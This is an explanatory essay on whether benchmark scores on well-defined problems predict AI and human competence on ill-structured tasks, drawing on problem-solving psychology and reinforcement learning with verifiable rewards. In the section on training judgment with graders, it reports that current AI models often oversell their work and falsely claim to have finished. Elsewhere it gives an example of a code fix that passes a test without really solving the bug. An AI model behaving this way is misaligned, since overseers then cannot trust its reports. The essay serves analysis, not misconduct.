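# Does benchmark success on well-defined problems predict competence on ill-structured tasks?

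## What separates well-defined problems from ill-structured tasks

A well-defined problem, such as converting miles to kilometres, has a stated starting point, goal and test of success, so anyone can check an answer. In an ill-structured task, such as deciding what a city should do about homelessness, the goal, the relevant information or the test of success is partly missing, is disputed, or becomes clear only during the work.

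Most formal tests use well-defined problems. According to SERC's teaching resource *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010), most textbook exercises in mathematics, science, engineering and business have right answers that students can reach by following a suitable procedure. Most benchmarks for AI models are similar. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, which lets developers compare many models. Yet much of the work that matters most to people, from running a company to making public policy, is ill-structured. How well a benchmark score predicts competence at such work depends on how the two kinds of task differ and on what "predict" means.

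### Where the distinction comes from

The psychologist Walter Reitman gave the first extensive account of what he called "ill-defined" problems in the 1960s. One of his examples was writing a fugue, a piece of music in which several voices take up one theme under strict rules. *Two Musical Episodes at the Piano Keyboard* (Bell, 2021) describes how Reitman and the pianist Marta Sánchez recorded a composer who talked aloud while writing a fugue over several days. The composer began with only the vague requirement that the result be a fugue. Other requirements emerged during the work, a process Reitman called "constraint proliferation". At one point the composer tried a syncopated counter-melody and dropped it because it repeated the theme. Avoiding that repetition had become part of the problem, though nobody had set it as a condition.

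Some years later Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, worked from the other end of the scale. Researchers had been using "ill structured" as a leftover category for anything that was not well structured. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, therefore listed six marks of a well-structured problem. Several of them rely on the idea of a problem space, which is a kind of map of every situation that a solver might reach or consider. In plain words, the marks are these:

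1. A definite criterion exists for judging a solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. The map shows the start, the goal and everything in between.
3. It also shows the possible moves, including moves that a solver might consider but could not legally make.
4. Anything the solver could learn about the problem has a place on the map.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the map gives the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
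6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

In 2000 the education researcher David Jonassen sorted problems into eleven types, ordered roughly from more structured to less. EduTechWiki's *Problem solving* lists them as logical, algorithmic, story, rule-using, decision-making, troubleshooting, diagnosis-solution, strategic performance, case analysis, design and dilemma. The rules of a logic puzzle are given, while no answer to a dilemma will reconcile the positions people hold on it. Jonassen proposed the list for discussion, and it is not a measured scale.

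### Simon's case against a sharp boundary

Simon did not believe that the six criteria divide problems into two groups, since almost no problem meets all of them. Even chess does not, although it looks like an ideal candidate. No player can compute the best move, so players and programs rely on rough estimates of who stands better. Each move on the real board is also final, and the opponent's reply can change the problem. Simon thought most problems reach us ill structured and become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver.

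Simon argues that people work through an ill-structured task as a series of small, well-defined problems. His example is an architect who has to design a house from a few wishes and a budget. Thinking of a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure. The structure brings to mind a roof, walls and utilities, and the utilities include heating. By this stage the problem is well defined, because the heating must keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, given how fast the walls lose heat. When that problem is done, the architect moves on to another. In Simon's model, a problem solver works on the current small problem, taking turns with a recognition process that keeps altering it by bringing in new goals, requirements and options from memory or from the world. The task is well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large". Organisations work in much the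 same way, with more people. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments settled the final details, each handling a fairly clear piece such as the guns, engines, wireless or boats.

If this is right, an ill-structured task is largely a series of well-defined problems, and anyone who is very good at those already has much of what the task takes. But Simon admitted that combining the solutions is difficult. An architect who solves the parts one at a time may undo an earlier solution without noticing, or may never think of some requirement. According to Murray, the hardest stage in the navy's case came when the departments' demands turned out to overlap and a round-table conference had to settle the compromises. A test of the separate parts would leave out that stage.

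Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, argued against Simon that well-structured and ill-structured problems really do differ. Goel compared professional designers, working on briefs such as an automated post office, with undergraduates solving a puzzle in which letters stand for digits and DONALD plus GERALD makes ROBERT. All of them talked aloud as they worked. Overt deduction accounted for 41% of the statements in the puzzle sessions and 1.3% in the design sessions. The designers also tried to change the brief to suit a solution they already knew, whereas changing the puzzle would have meant not doing the task. The comparison rests on only three design sessions and two puzzle sessions. Because it set experts against undergraduates, some of the gap may come from the people rather than the tasks, though a gap that large is hard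 to attribute to the people alone.

Reed (2015), a former collaborator of Simon's, revisited the question after four decades of further research in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*. Reed mostly sided with Simon, concluding that the same basic processes occur in puzzles, classroom exercises and design but apply differently as problems become less structured. For instance, the common method of picking whichever move most reduces the distance to the goal is of little use to someone who does not know what the goal looks like.

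A small gap in the stated rules can make a problem much harder. In one puzzle that Reed describes, solvers see III = III + III in matchsticks and must move one match to make the statement correct. The answer is III = III = III. People found this very hard until they were told that two equals signs were allowed, and then it was as easy as the other puzzles in the set. Reed also reports an experiment by Ash and Wiley with two versions of a coin puzzle. Working memory span, a common laboratory measure of how much a person can hold in mind at once, predicted success on the version that needed a demanding search but not on the version that needed only a new way of seeing the coins. This is limited evidence that a measure can predict one kind of success but not a closely related kind, since it comes from a single experiment on small puzzles.

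So Simon may be right that well-defined and ill-structured problems require the same abilities, and Goel may also be right that they require them in different proportions. The proportions matter a lot for prediction, because if two people (or two AI models) have different strengths, the one that does better on well-defined problems could do worse on ill-structured ones.

### Six features of ill-structured tasks

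A task can be ill-structured in several ways, which often occur together but need not. The goal may be unclear, or several goals may conflict. There may be no agreed way to check the result. Goel points out that design has better and worse answers but no right and wrong ones. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, called problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science handles. Context may be missing, often because people know it but haven't written it down. Feedback may be late or ambiguous. Mistakes may be irreversible. Other people may react to what the solver does, which changes the situation. *Complex problem solving*, an article on how psychologists study such tasks, also includes situations that change on their own while the solver is working.

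Many activities have only some of these features. In chess, the opponent reacts and moves can't be taken back, but the goal is clear and no one disputes a checkmate. There is no agreed way to check whether a poem succeeds, but the poet can throw away fifty drafts without consequence.

Two software jobs show the features at their extremes. In the first, an online shop charges customers twice if they press the payment button twice, and the maintainers have written a test that fails now and should pass once the bug is fixed. In the second, a note-taking app has lost a third of its users in a year, and the owner wants to know what the app should become.

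| Feature | Fixing the payment bug | Deciding what the app should become |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goal | No. One order, one charge. | Yes. Growth, profit and the loyalty of existing users pull in different directions. |
| No agreed check | No. The test passes or fails. | Yes. Two experienced managers can read the same plan and disagree. |
| Missing context | Mostly no. The code and the bug report contain nearly everything. | Yes. Nobody knows quite why the users left. |
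| Slow or ambiguous feedback | No. The test takes seconds. | Yes. Sales figures take months and may move for other reasons. |
| Irreversible mistakes | No, on a private copy of the code. Yes, once the repair handles real payments. | Yes. Users who leave over a bad redesign may never come back. |
| Other people who react | No. | Yes. Rivals copy, users complain, staff resign. |

The entry on irreversible mistakes is less clear-cut than the others because the risk of a repair depends on where the programmer makes it. Someone who turns a real job into a benchmark task will usually run it on a private copy, which makes mistakes reversible even though the problem itself is unchanged.

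Bugs like this one differ from product strategy in all six features, so if a model does worse on strategy, we can't tell from that comparison which feature was responsible. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has tried to deal with this by counting how many of 16 such features a task has, a score it calls messiness.

Most real programming falls between the payment bug and the ailing app. In *Considering Ill-Definedness Of Problems From The Aspect Of Solution Space*, Le, Menzel and Pinkwart (2010) sorted programming exercises into five classes. Class 1 asks the student to fill in one missing operator, class 2 to complete a formula, and class 3 to choose among a few known strategies. Class 4 asks for a whole calculator, which a programmer could build in many ways. Class 5 asks for an investment simulation system that different groups of users will accept as useful. The programmer's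 freedom grows with every class, but only the class 5 system has to be judged by opinion. A tester can still verify the calculator however the programmer built it, so a task can be very open in its methods and still be well-defined.

### Difficulty is a separate matter

How well defined a problem is doesn't depend on how hard it is. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody could prove it for more than 350 years, but it was well defined throughout, because everyone knew what the statement meant and what would count as a proof. Reed classes checkers as well structured, although the game has about 500 billion billion possible positions and hundreds of computers took nearly two decades to find a way of playing that never loses. Choosing a birthday card for a colleague is ill-structured but takes five minutes.

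Researchers do not always distinguish a problem's difficulty from its lack of structure. *Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving* finds at least three meanings of "complex problem solving" in use, one of which is little more than ordinary problem solving with harder questions. Simon's list also mixes the two, because his sixth mark requires a practicable amount of computation, and a problem can fail it just by being too hard for the solver. Simon even argued that ingenuity in proving a theorem usually means bringing in knowledge from outside the original problem space, which would make hard proofs partly ill structured. This has some merit as a description of how mathematicians think, but it makes structure depend on who is solving the problem. A stronger solver would then turn ill-structured tasks into well-defined ones merely by finding them easier. Defining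 structure by the stated start, goal and test avoids this dependence on the solver.

Confusing a lack of structure with difficulty can lead to wrong conclusions about why a model fails. If a model fixes most small bugs but fails at most product-planning tasks, the planning tasks may simply be longer and harder. To show that missing structure causes the failures, an experimenter has to compare tasks of similar difficulty or measure difficulty separately, for example by how long skilled people take.

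### What a benchmark score could predict

An automated grader implements Simon's first mark in software. It is a program, such as a set of tests for a piece of code, that grades an answer as right or wrong without human judgment. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, which is largely why benchmark makers prefer tasks that allow one. Developers also use such checks in training on verifiable rewards, where a model earns a reward each time its output passes. Some benchmarks instead use humans or a second AI model as judges, so their scores depend partly on the judge's taste.

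"Predict" has at least four meanings here, and the evidence can be good for one but poor for another. The figures below are invented. Four AI models, A to D, are released in that order, a year apart. Each tries to fix a set of bugs, and an automated grader marks the fixes. Each also writes a set of plans for struggling products, and a panel of experienced managers decides which plans they would adopt.

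| Model | Bugs fixed | Product plans the panel would adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% |
| B | 60% | 15% |
| C | 75% | 21% |
| D | 90% | 30% |

Comparing ranks shows whether models that do better on bugs also do better on plans. Here they always do, so a firm that only had to choose between B and D could safely use the bug scores.

The bug-fixing score is a poor predictor of level, meaning the actual score on planning. Model B fixes 60% of the bugs but writes an acceptable plan only 15% of the time. A manager who let B set strategy because of the 60% would greatly overestimate its ability to plan. One could use the whole table to estimate that a new model with 75% on bugs would score about 21% on plans. But that is possible only because a panel has already done the slow work of judging plans, and the same conversion might not hold for a model built in a different way.

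Trend concerns the rate of improvement over time, which matters most to forecasters. Whether plan scores keep pace with bug scores can depend on the unit. From A to D, the bug score rises by 50 percentage points and the plan score by only 22, so plans seem to lag. But the bug score slightly more than doubles, while the plan score nearly quadruples. Two analysts could draw opposite conclusions from these four models, so readers have reason to ask what was measured when someone describes a gap as "closing" or "widening".

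Transfer means that training on one kind of work improves performance on the other. A table like this one can't show whether that happened, even if the two rankings match perfectly. Model D may be larger than A and have more and better training data of every kind, which alone could raise both scores even if practice on bugs didn't help with the plans. Testing for transfer requires an experiment in which a developer trains one copy of a model on bug fixing, leaves a second copy unchanged, and has the panel judge plans from both without knowing which copy wrote them.

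## Theoretical reasons to expect transfer or to doubt it

Because an experiment like that is slow and expensive, much of the debate about transfer rests on argument. People who expect skill at well-defined problems to carry over usually argue that ill-structured tasks are made up of parts that require the same skill. Doubters argue that such tasks also need a different kind of judgment or, for AI, that developers can train a model directly for whatever a benchmark measures.

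### Chaining well-defined pieces

The argument for transfer starts from Simon's account of how an architect designs a house, and runs as follows:

1. Every ill-structured task breaks down into well-defined pieces.
2. A solver with high scores on well-defined problems can do the pieces.
3. The solver can also find the right pieces, join up the results and repair mistakes along the way.
4. So a solver with high scores can do the whole task.

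Benchmark success is direct evidence that a solver can handle the well-defined parts of an ill-structured task, but not that it can identify those parts, combine them, or correct its mistakes.

Repair matters because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) starts from a simple case in which a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. Its chance of getting through t steps is pᵗ, so it succeeds half the time on tasks of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step that is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer. A model that is 99% accurate but fixes nine in ten of its errors is left with one error per thousand steps, so it also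 reaches 693.

Real models depart from this arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with whole numbers. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own. Larger models still did this, but models that reason at length before answering did not, and one of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

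Errors can also cluster at a few steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a puzzle in which the solver swaps two blocks of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping them along a line. They told the models the best strategy and, in one condition, asked for each move in a separate call with no memory of earlier moves. Most moves caused almost no errors, but on a few, a model went wrong more than half the time and kept making the same mistake, so a majority vote among repeated attempts selected the wrong move. Working one move at a time, o4-mini failed once there were more than 11 pieces a side. When it could look eight moves ahead at the difficult points, it solved the version with 13 a side, which takes 195 moves, in 76% of runs. So breaking a task into steps helps, but a solver that sees only one step at a time can't tell when an earlier step has gone wrong.

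Both experiments tested the argument under favorable conditions, since the models received a correct plan and every step had a right answer. Models repair their errors much less dependably without an outside check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, reports that models correcting their own reasoning unaided do not reliably become more accurate and sometimes become less so. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 started at 66% accuracy and fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model started at 94% and fixed only 16.7%. Those fixes would raise the strongest model's accuracy by one percentage point, a gain it would lose if it also changed just over 1% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

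Finding the right well-defined pieces of an ill-structured task is harder still, and may be possible only in hindsight. Suppose the owner of the ailing note-taking app gives the problem to a model. The model can do well-defined tasks such as counting how many users left each month, sorting the complaints and estimating the cost of each proposed feature. But if most of the users left because their employers had bought a rival's office package, and none of the tasks covers employers, the plan will be bad even if the model does every task perfectly. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* makes a similar objection to an extreme scheme of delegation devised by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In that essay's account of the scheme, a person passes parts of a question to AI assistants, which pass on smaller parts until each is trivial. The objection is that people often don't understand what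 they want or what to pay attention to, so the delegated work comes back with faults that nobody notices.

### Judging what counts as an answer

In 1983, the psychologist Karen Strohm Kitchener gave a general reason for doubt by distinguishing three levels of thinking. In cognition, people compute, read, memorise and solve problems. In metacognition, they monitor how that work is going. In epistemic cognition, they consider what anyone can know about the question, how certain an answer could be and what would justify it. A pupil doing long division needs only the first two, to work out the digits and check them. An official deciding whether to inoculate health workers against smallpox must also decide what evidence, if any, would settle the matter.

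People differ a great deal in this last respect. In *Reflective Judgment*, King and Kitchener (2004) describe seven stages, drawing on hundreds of people's responses to controversial questions. At the earliest stages, people assume that every question has one correct answer, which some authority usually knows, so they treat all problems as well structured. One respondent at the fourth stage, where most college students are, thought two opposing views were equally accurate because nobody could prove either. A respondent at the seventh stage thought the Egyptians very probably built the pyramids but was reluctant to call any view simply right or wrong.

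Kitchener's model implies that ill-structured tasks require epistemic cognition but well-defined problems do not, because whoever set a well-defined problem has already decided what counts as an answer. A person could therefore be excellent at well-defined problems and poor at ill-structured tasks.

But the model shows only that such a gap is possible. If people who calculate well also tend to weigh evidence well, a mathematics test will still rank them correctly on both. The doubt is serious only if the abilities vary separately, and the experiment in *Cognitive processes in well-defined and ill-defined problem solving* suggests that they do. The model is also hard to apply to AI. Kitchener thought that epistemic cognition develops years after the other two levels, but language models learn from the writing of people at every stage, so human development is a poor guide to the order in which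 they acquire these abilities.

### What intelligence tests sample

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni made a different argument in his 2022 essay *Why aren't smart people happier?* It concerns the general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation among scores on many tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he took this as a sign of one general mental ability. Researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern since.

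Mastroianni accepts that scores on different tests correlate, but thinks Spearman misinterpreted this. French and mathematics look very different, yet tests of them have four things in common. The relationships between the variables are stable. Nobody disputes whether something is a problem or whether someone has solved it. The relevant information and the possible actions are finite. The same process works again when the details change. A standardised test needs indisputable answers, so its items must have these features. If every test samples only well-defined problems, correlations among the tests can't reveal a general ability that also covers ill-defined ones.

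The argument about sampling is right, but it does not support Mastroianni's stronger claim that the two kinds of problem "require completely different problem-solving skills". Tests that leave out ill-structured tasks can't show whether skill carries over to them. To address this, Mastroianni treats living a happy life as an ill-structured problem and looks at whether people with higher scores are happier. Among 30,346 people in an American survey, the correlation between scores on a short vocabulary test and happiness was close to zero (−0.06).

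But happiness is a weak measure of problem-solving, because it also depends on temperament and luck, and some people would rather have status or money. The essay's examples of brilliant people with terrible beliefs, such as the chess champion Bobby Fischer, also prove little, since even a strong correlation allows exceptions. Mastroianni also grants that intelligence tests predict what kind of job people get, and many jobs involve ill-structured work. Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* takes a more modest position that seems easier to defend. It argues that intelligence tests leave out a large part of mental life, including the ability to think rationally, which even a very intelligent person can lack.

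Mastroianni also called AI "hopeless" at poorly defined problems, because people must define a problem before they can choose the data to train a model on it. He argued that GPT-3 does not really write film scripts because it only predicts the next word. This confuses the training exercise with what the model learns from it. Predicting the next line of a good script is a well-defined exercise, but a model that does it well has learned something about scripts. How much it has learned is open to question. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, points out that for most tasks the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed's example is the AI model Claude, which writes compelling advice about the card game Dominion but does not play it especially well.

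### How developers train on checkable tasks

The argument specific to AI depends on the details of training on verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the method its full name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In one common version, which *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, it works like this:

1. The developer collects problems with known answers. For code, a set of tests can do the same job.
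2. The model makes several attempts at one problem.
3. A program, the verifier, checks each attempt and gives it a reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.
5. It then adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
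6. The process repeats over thousands of problems.

Suppose a model tries to fix the payment bug eight times and two fixes pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a score of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training pushes the model towards whatever it did in the two passing attempts. If all eight had failed, no attempt would have beaten the average and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

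Whether success transfers depends on what the check tests. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker, but can learn solutions that pass the check and fail to generalise. For example, a fix could pass the shop's test by blocking any second payment from the same customer, even one the customer meant to make.

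An automatically graded benchmark needs a precise task and a program that can mark the answer, and so does training that rewards a model for correct answers. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, conclude that any task precise enough to benchmark is precise enough to optimise for. They note that some leading evaluation platforms, such as Harbor, are also used for training. Keeping the test questions secret helps only a little when the developer can train on thousands of similar ones. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* goes further, proposing that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The relationship isn't strictly proportional, because a problem can be trivial to check and still so hard that every attempt fails, which leaves the model no successes to learn from.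 Still, benchmarks use the kinds of tasks that developers can most easily train models on, so they are a biased sample of what a model might have to do.

### Checks that also help during the work

In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that checkability helps models after training as well as during it. His argument appears in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). A model working on a checkable program can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and run them again. It may make poor decisions along the way, but few are fatal, because the next round of tests exposes them. This process provides the error correction that the decomposition argument needs. It works best when the tests take few resources to run and the model can improve the program a little at a time, and less well when the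 task requires a clever new idea.

Greenblatt sorts tasks into those the model can easily check for itself, those a developer can check but the model cannot, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Writing a program with public tests belongs in the first group, while writing the same program with hidden tests might belong in the second. Greenblatt's impression is that performance falls much more between the first and second groups than between the second and third. If so, much of the advantage on checkable tasks, which Greenblatt puts at around twentyfold in task length, comes from the model being able to check its work as it goes, and so depends on the working conditions as well as the model. This comparison is based on Greenblatt's own trials and demonstrations by others, so it is more an informed judgment than a measurement.

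### Robots that learn in simulation

Some tasks are hard to train on because nobody can build a realistic place to practise them. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), the journalist Timothy Lee compares this problem to what robotics engineers call the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulation and the real world. The robotics company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk, collecting years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way because a hammer slips and turns in the hand, while the floor stays still under a walking robot. A small error in the simulated friction can teach a technique that fails with a real hammer.

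Lee argues that Go, programming and mathematics are like walking. Go and programming languages have exact rules, so practice inside a computer closely matches the real activity, and mathematicians can state proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Law and sales are more like hammering, because they involve other people, whom nobody can simulate well. Lee infers from this that AI will be slow to replace workers in most professions.

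The comparison explains why two features of ill-structured tasks, missing context and people who react, should slow training down. It doesn't explain other obstacles, such as the lack of an agreed way to grade poems, which a model can write without a simulated world. Lee's argument also assumes that a model gains little on tasks it can't practise. But a lawyer with good general reasoning can handle a kind of dispute that never came up in training, and a model might do the same, though the comparison doesn't establish how much ability a model can gain indirectly.

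### A two-part model of scores

A simple model makes this dispute easier to see. Suppose that a benchmark score B is the sum of general ability G, which helps with any task, and a skill S that helps only with checkable tasks. A model's score on ill-structured tasks, I, depends on G alone:

B = G + S

I = G

Here are three imaginary AI models, with scores in points.

| AI model | General ability (G) | Skill specific to checkable tasks (S) | Benchmark score (B) | Ill-structured score (I) |
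|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Same model after heavy practice on checkable tasks | 30 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Model with broader improvements | 45 | 15 | 60 | 45 |

Heavy practice raises the benchmark score from 40 to 70 without improving performance on ill-structured tasks. The practised model beats the broadly improved one by 10 points on the benchmark but loses to it by 15 on ill-structured tasks. Greenblatt's point about checks during the work complicates this, because S then includes help from the environment. Removing the test suite lowers B, even though the model is the same.

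The correlation between benchmark scores (B) and performance on ill-structured tasks (I) depends on how developers behave. If general ability (G) and benchmark-specific skill (S) vary independently and by equal amounts across models, the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If richer developers invest more in both, so that S is always half of G, the correlation is 1. S still contributes nothing to ill-structured work in that case, so matching rankings don't prove transfer.

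People who accept these equations could still disagree about how practice on checkable tasks affects G. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant controlled test in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, using the same training algorithm. They trained one copy on competition mathematics with a verifier, and another on open-ended chat with rewards from a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

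| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

The two trained copies scored almost the same on mathematics, but one did more than twice as well at chat, a difference the mathematics scores alone would not show. This fits the two-part model. But mathematics practice raised the chat score by 25.6 points, a little under half the gain from chat practice, so the claim that checkable practice adds nothing to G looks too strong. Some of that gain may come from basic skills, such as giving a complete answer, because the starting model had not been trained as an assistant. Chat practice improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did, although it never showed the model a correct answer. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times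 as many prompts, scored only 30.3 on chat, so more checkable data did not close the gap.

The experiment used small models and single replies, and an AI judge scored the chat. Answering one open-ended question is very different from running a company, where feedback is slow and mistakes can be permanent.

### Training judgment with graders

Developers can train judgment directly, rather than relying on transfer from mathematics, by having people or AI models grade work that no program can check. The usual method, according to *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), is to collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. The reward model can then grade far more answers than people could. This training adds a third quantity to the two-part model, a skill specific to ill-structured tasks. Most automatically graded benchmarks would not measure that skill, so a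 benchmark score could understate what a model can do.

For this to work, the graders have to recognise good work, which takes much of the same judgment the model is supposed to learn. They also have to be hard to fool. Greenblatt reports in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that current models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large tasks and tasks that are hard to check by program. Graders who miss this behaviour will reward it, and further training will make it more common. Developers may have to repeat the effort field by field, because in Greenblatt's experience good judgment in one field does not carry over well to others.

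The graders also need real outcomes to grade. Tom Reed argues that for many tasks the necessary information doesn't exist until someone acts. For example, nobody knows what customers will buy until a company offers it to them. Reed admits this is partly a guess. He may be too pessimistic about fields with good historical records, where a developer could hide the outcome of an old case and ask the model what to do.

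Feedback on ill-structured tasks can also be much slower. Each of Yin and colleagues' main training runs graded about 61,000 answers in roughly three hours, while the owner of the note-taking app can try perhaps one redesign a year. A panel of managers could grade plans sooner, without waiting for them to be tried, but grading thousands an hour would require replacing the panel with a reward model. Training would then favour plans that the reward model scores highly, whether or not they would bring back any users.

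## Studies that give the same people both kinds of problem

Psychologists can check whether the two abilities vary separately by giving the same people both kinds of problem and comparing the scores. They usually report the result as a correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if one score is no guide to the other. If the scores follow bell curves and two people are picked at random, the one who did better on the well-defined problems will also do better on the ill-structured task 50% of the time at a correlation of 0, 60% at 0.3, 67% at 0.5 and 80% at 0.8.

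### Direct comparisons

Gregory Schraw, Michael Dunkle and Lisa Bendixen gave the same people both kinds of problem in 1995 to test Kitchener's three-level model. In *Cognitive processes in well-defined and ill-defined problem solving*, they counted a problem as well defined if it had a single, guaranteed solution, and as ill defined if it had several possible solutions, none of them guaranteed. They predicted that performance on the two would be independent, and that people's beliefs about knowledge and how one acquires it would relate only to performance on the ill-defined problems. Both predictions held, and they concluded that the two kinds of problem require separate cognitive processes.

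If the scores are independent, the bet is no better than a coin toss. But random error in the scoring can hide a real link. The ill-defined scores were related to beliefs, so they must have picked up some real difference between people, though perhaps not accurately enough to reveal a moderate link with the well-defined scores.

Twelve years earlier, Carlson, Ward and Woisetschlaeger (1983) at Educational Testing Service had reached the opposite result in *Ill-Structured Problems as Multiple-Choice Items*. They tried out a new kind of reasoning question in which test-takers had to supply some of the assumptions. They compared it with two standard kinds of logical reasoning question and found no sign that it measured a different ability. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the multiple-choice questions still had an agreed answer despite the missing context. A problem may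 need to lack an agreed answer, not just a few assumptions, before it tests a different ability.

An astronomy study falls between these two. In *Predictors of well‐structured and ill‐structured problem solving in an astronomy simulation*, Shin, Jonassen and McGee (2003) had students answer two sets of open-ended questions, one well structured and one ill structured, and scored both using written marking guides. Knowledge of the subject and skill at justifying an answer predicted both scores. Attitudes to science and "regulation of cognition", meaning how well students plan and monitor their own thinking, predicted only the ill-structured score.

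Shin and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of problem require different component skills. But two of the four predictors are common to both, so students who know the subject and can justify their answers should tend to do well on both, and performance on one is unlikely to be completely independent of performance on the other. The differences are also less certain than the overlap, because a measure can narrowly reach statistical significance for one score and narrowly miss it for the other even if its real effect on the two is similar. The results don't fit Kitchener's model neatly either, since in that model people monitor their thinking on both kinds of problem.

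The study seems to have grown out of Hong's doctoral dissertation, *The Relationship Between Well-Structured And Ill-Structured Problem Solving In Multimedia Simulation* (1998). Hong set out to test whether the skills for well-structured problems are necessary but not sufficient for ill-structured ones. If they are, an examiner could use a test of well-structured problems to rule people out but not to pick the best. Finding that success on ill-structured problems has extra predictors supports "not sufficient". To support "necessary", a researcher would have to show that hardly anyone who fails the well-structured problems succeeds at the ill-structured ones.

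*Implications of task structure on self-regulated learning and achievement* (Lodewyk, Winne and Jamieson-Noel, 2009) makes it possible to quantify the link between performance on the two kinds of problem. In this classroom study, 89 tenth-grade science students in western Canada each did two projects on cancer. For the well-structured project, they filled in a template about one form of cancer and their own risk of getting it. They were given a packet of resources and clear marking criteria. For the ill-structured project, they imagined themselves on a task force deciding how the government should divide its money between prevention and treatment. They had to find their own information and did not know exactly how the marker would grade their work.

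The average grade was 71 on the well-structured project and 67 on the ill-structured one. Students' motivation accounted for 21% of the variation in the ill-structured grade but did not significantly predict the well-structured grade. The averages, the spread of the grades and the test statistic imply a correlation of about 0.49 between the two grades. At that correlation, if two students were picked at random, the one with the higher grade on the well-structured project would also have the higher grade on the ill-structured one about two times in three.

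The correlation may be weaker for other tasks. Both projects concerned cancer, and the same researcher marked both and gave marks for clear expression and tidy format in each, so some of the correlation may come from writing skill. The well-structured project was also a written report, which is much closer to the task-force project than a set of equations would be.

### Running a simulated town

A larger body of evidence comes from psychological research on complex problem solving. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and colleagues had people act as mayor of a small simulated town, Lohhausen, to bring the demands of real life into the laboratory. Such simulations share features of ill-structured tasks, such as vague goals and missing information, and the player has to watch many connected variables at once.

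According to *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (Süß and Kretzschmar, 2018), the pioneers of this research found correlations of about zero between success in the simulations and scores on intelligence tests. They took this to mean that the tests measured mere "test intelligence" and that running a complex system required a separate ability, which Dörner called operative intelligence. But they had not shown that people who did well in one simulation also did well in others, as one would expect if all the simulations drew on a single new ability.

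### How a real link can go missing

Most of those early studies scored each person on a single run, so one unlucky decision in the second month could ruin a good manager's result. Psychologists call a score's freedom from this kind of random error its reliability, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no random error. Researchers can estimate it by giving everyone two versions of the same task and checking how closely the scores agree. Low reliability is a particular problem for ill-structured tasks. Leighton, Rogers and Maguire (1999), in *Assessment of Student Problem-Solving on Ill-Defined Tasks*, note that informal, everyday tasks normally fall short of acceptable reliability when teachers or researchers use them as tests.

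Suppose an intelligence test has a reliability of 0.6, a simulation has a reliability of 0.5, and the scores correlate at 0.25. To estimate what the correlation would be without random error, a researcher divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.25 / √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.25 / 0.548 ≈ 0.46

So a link that looks weak may be moderate but poorly measured. But the corrected figure describes the underlying abilities, so an employer who has only the test scores and wants to predict the result of an actual run still has to work with 0.25. The correction works by division, so it would raise 0.10 to 0.18 but leave a result of exactly zero unchanged.

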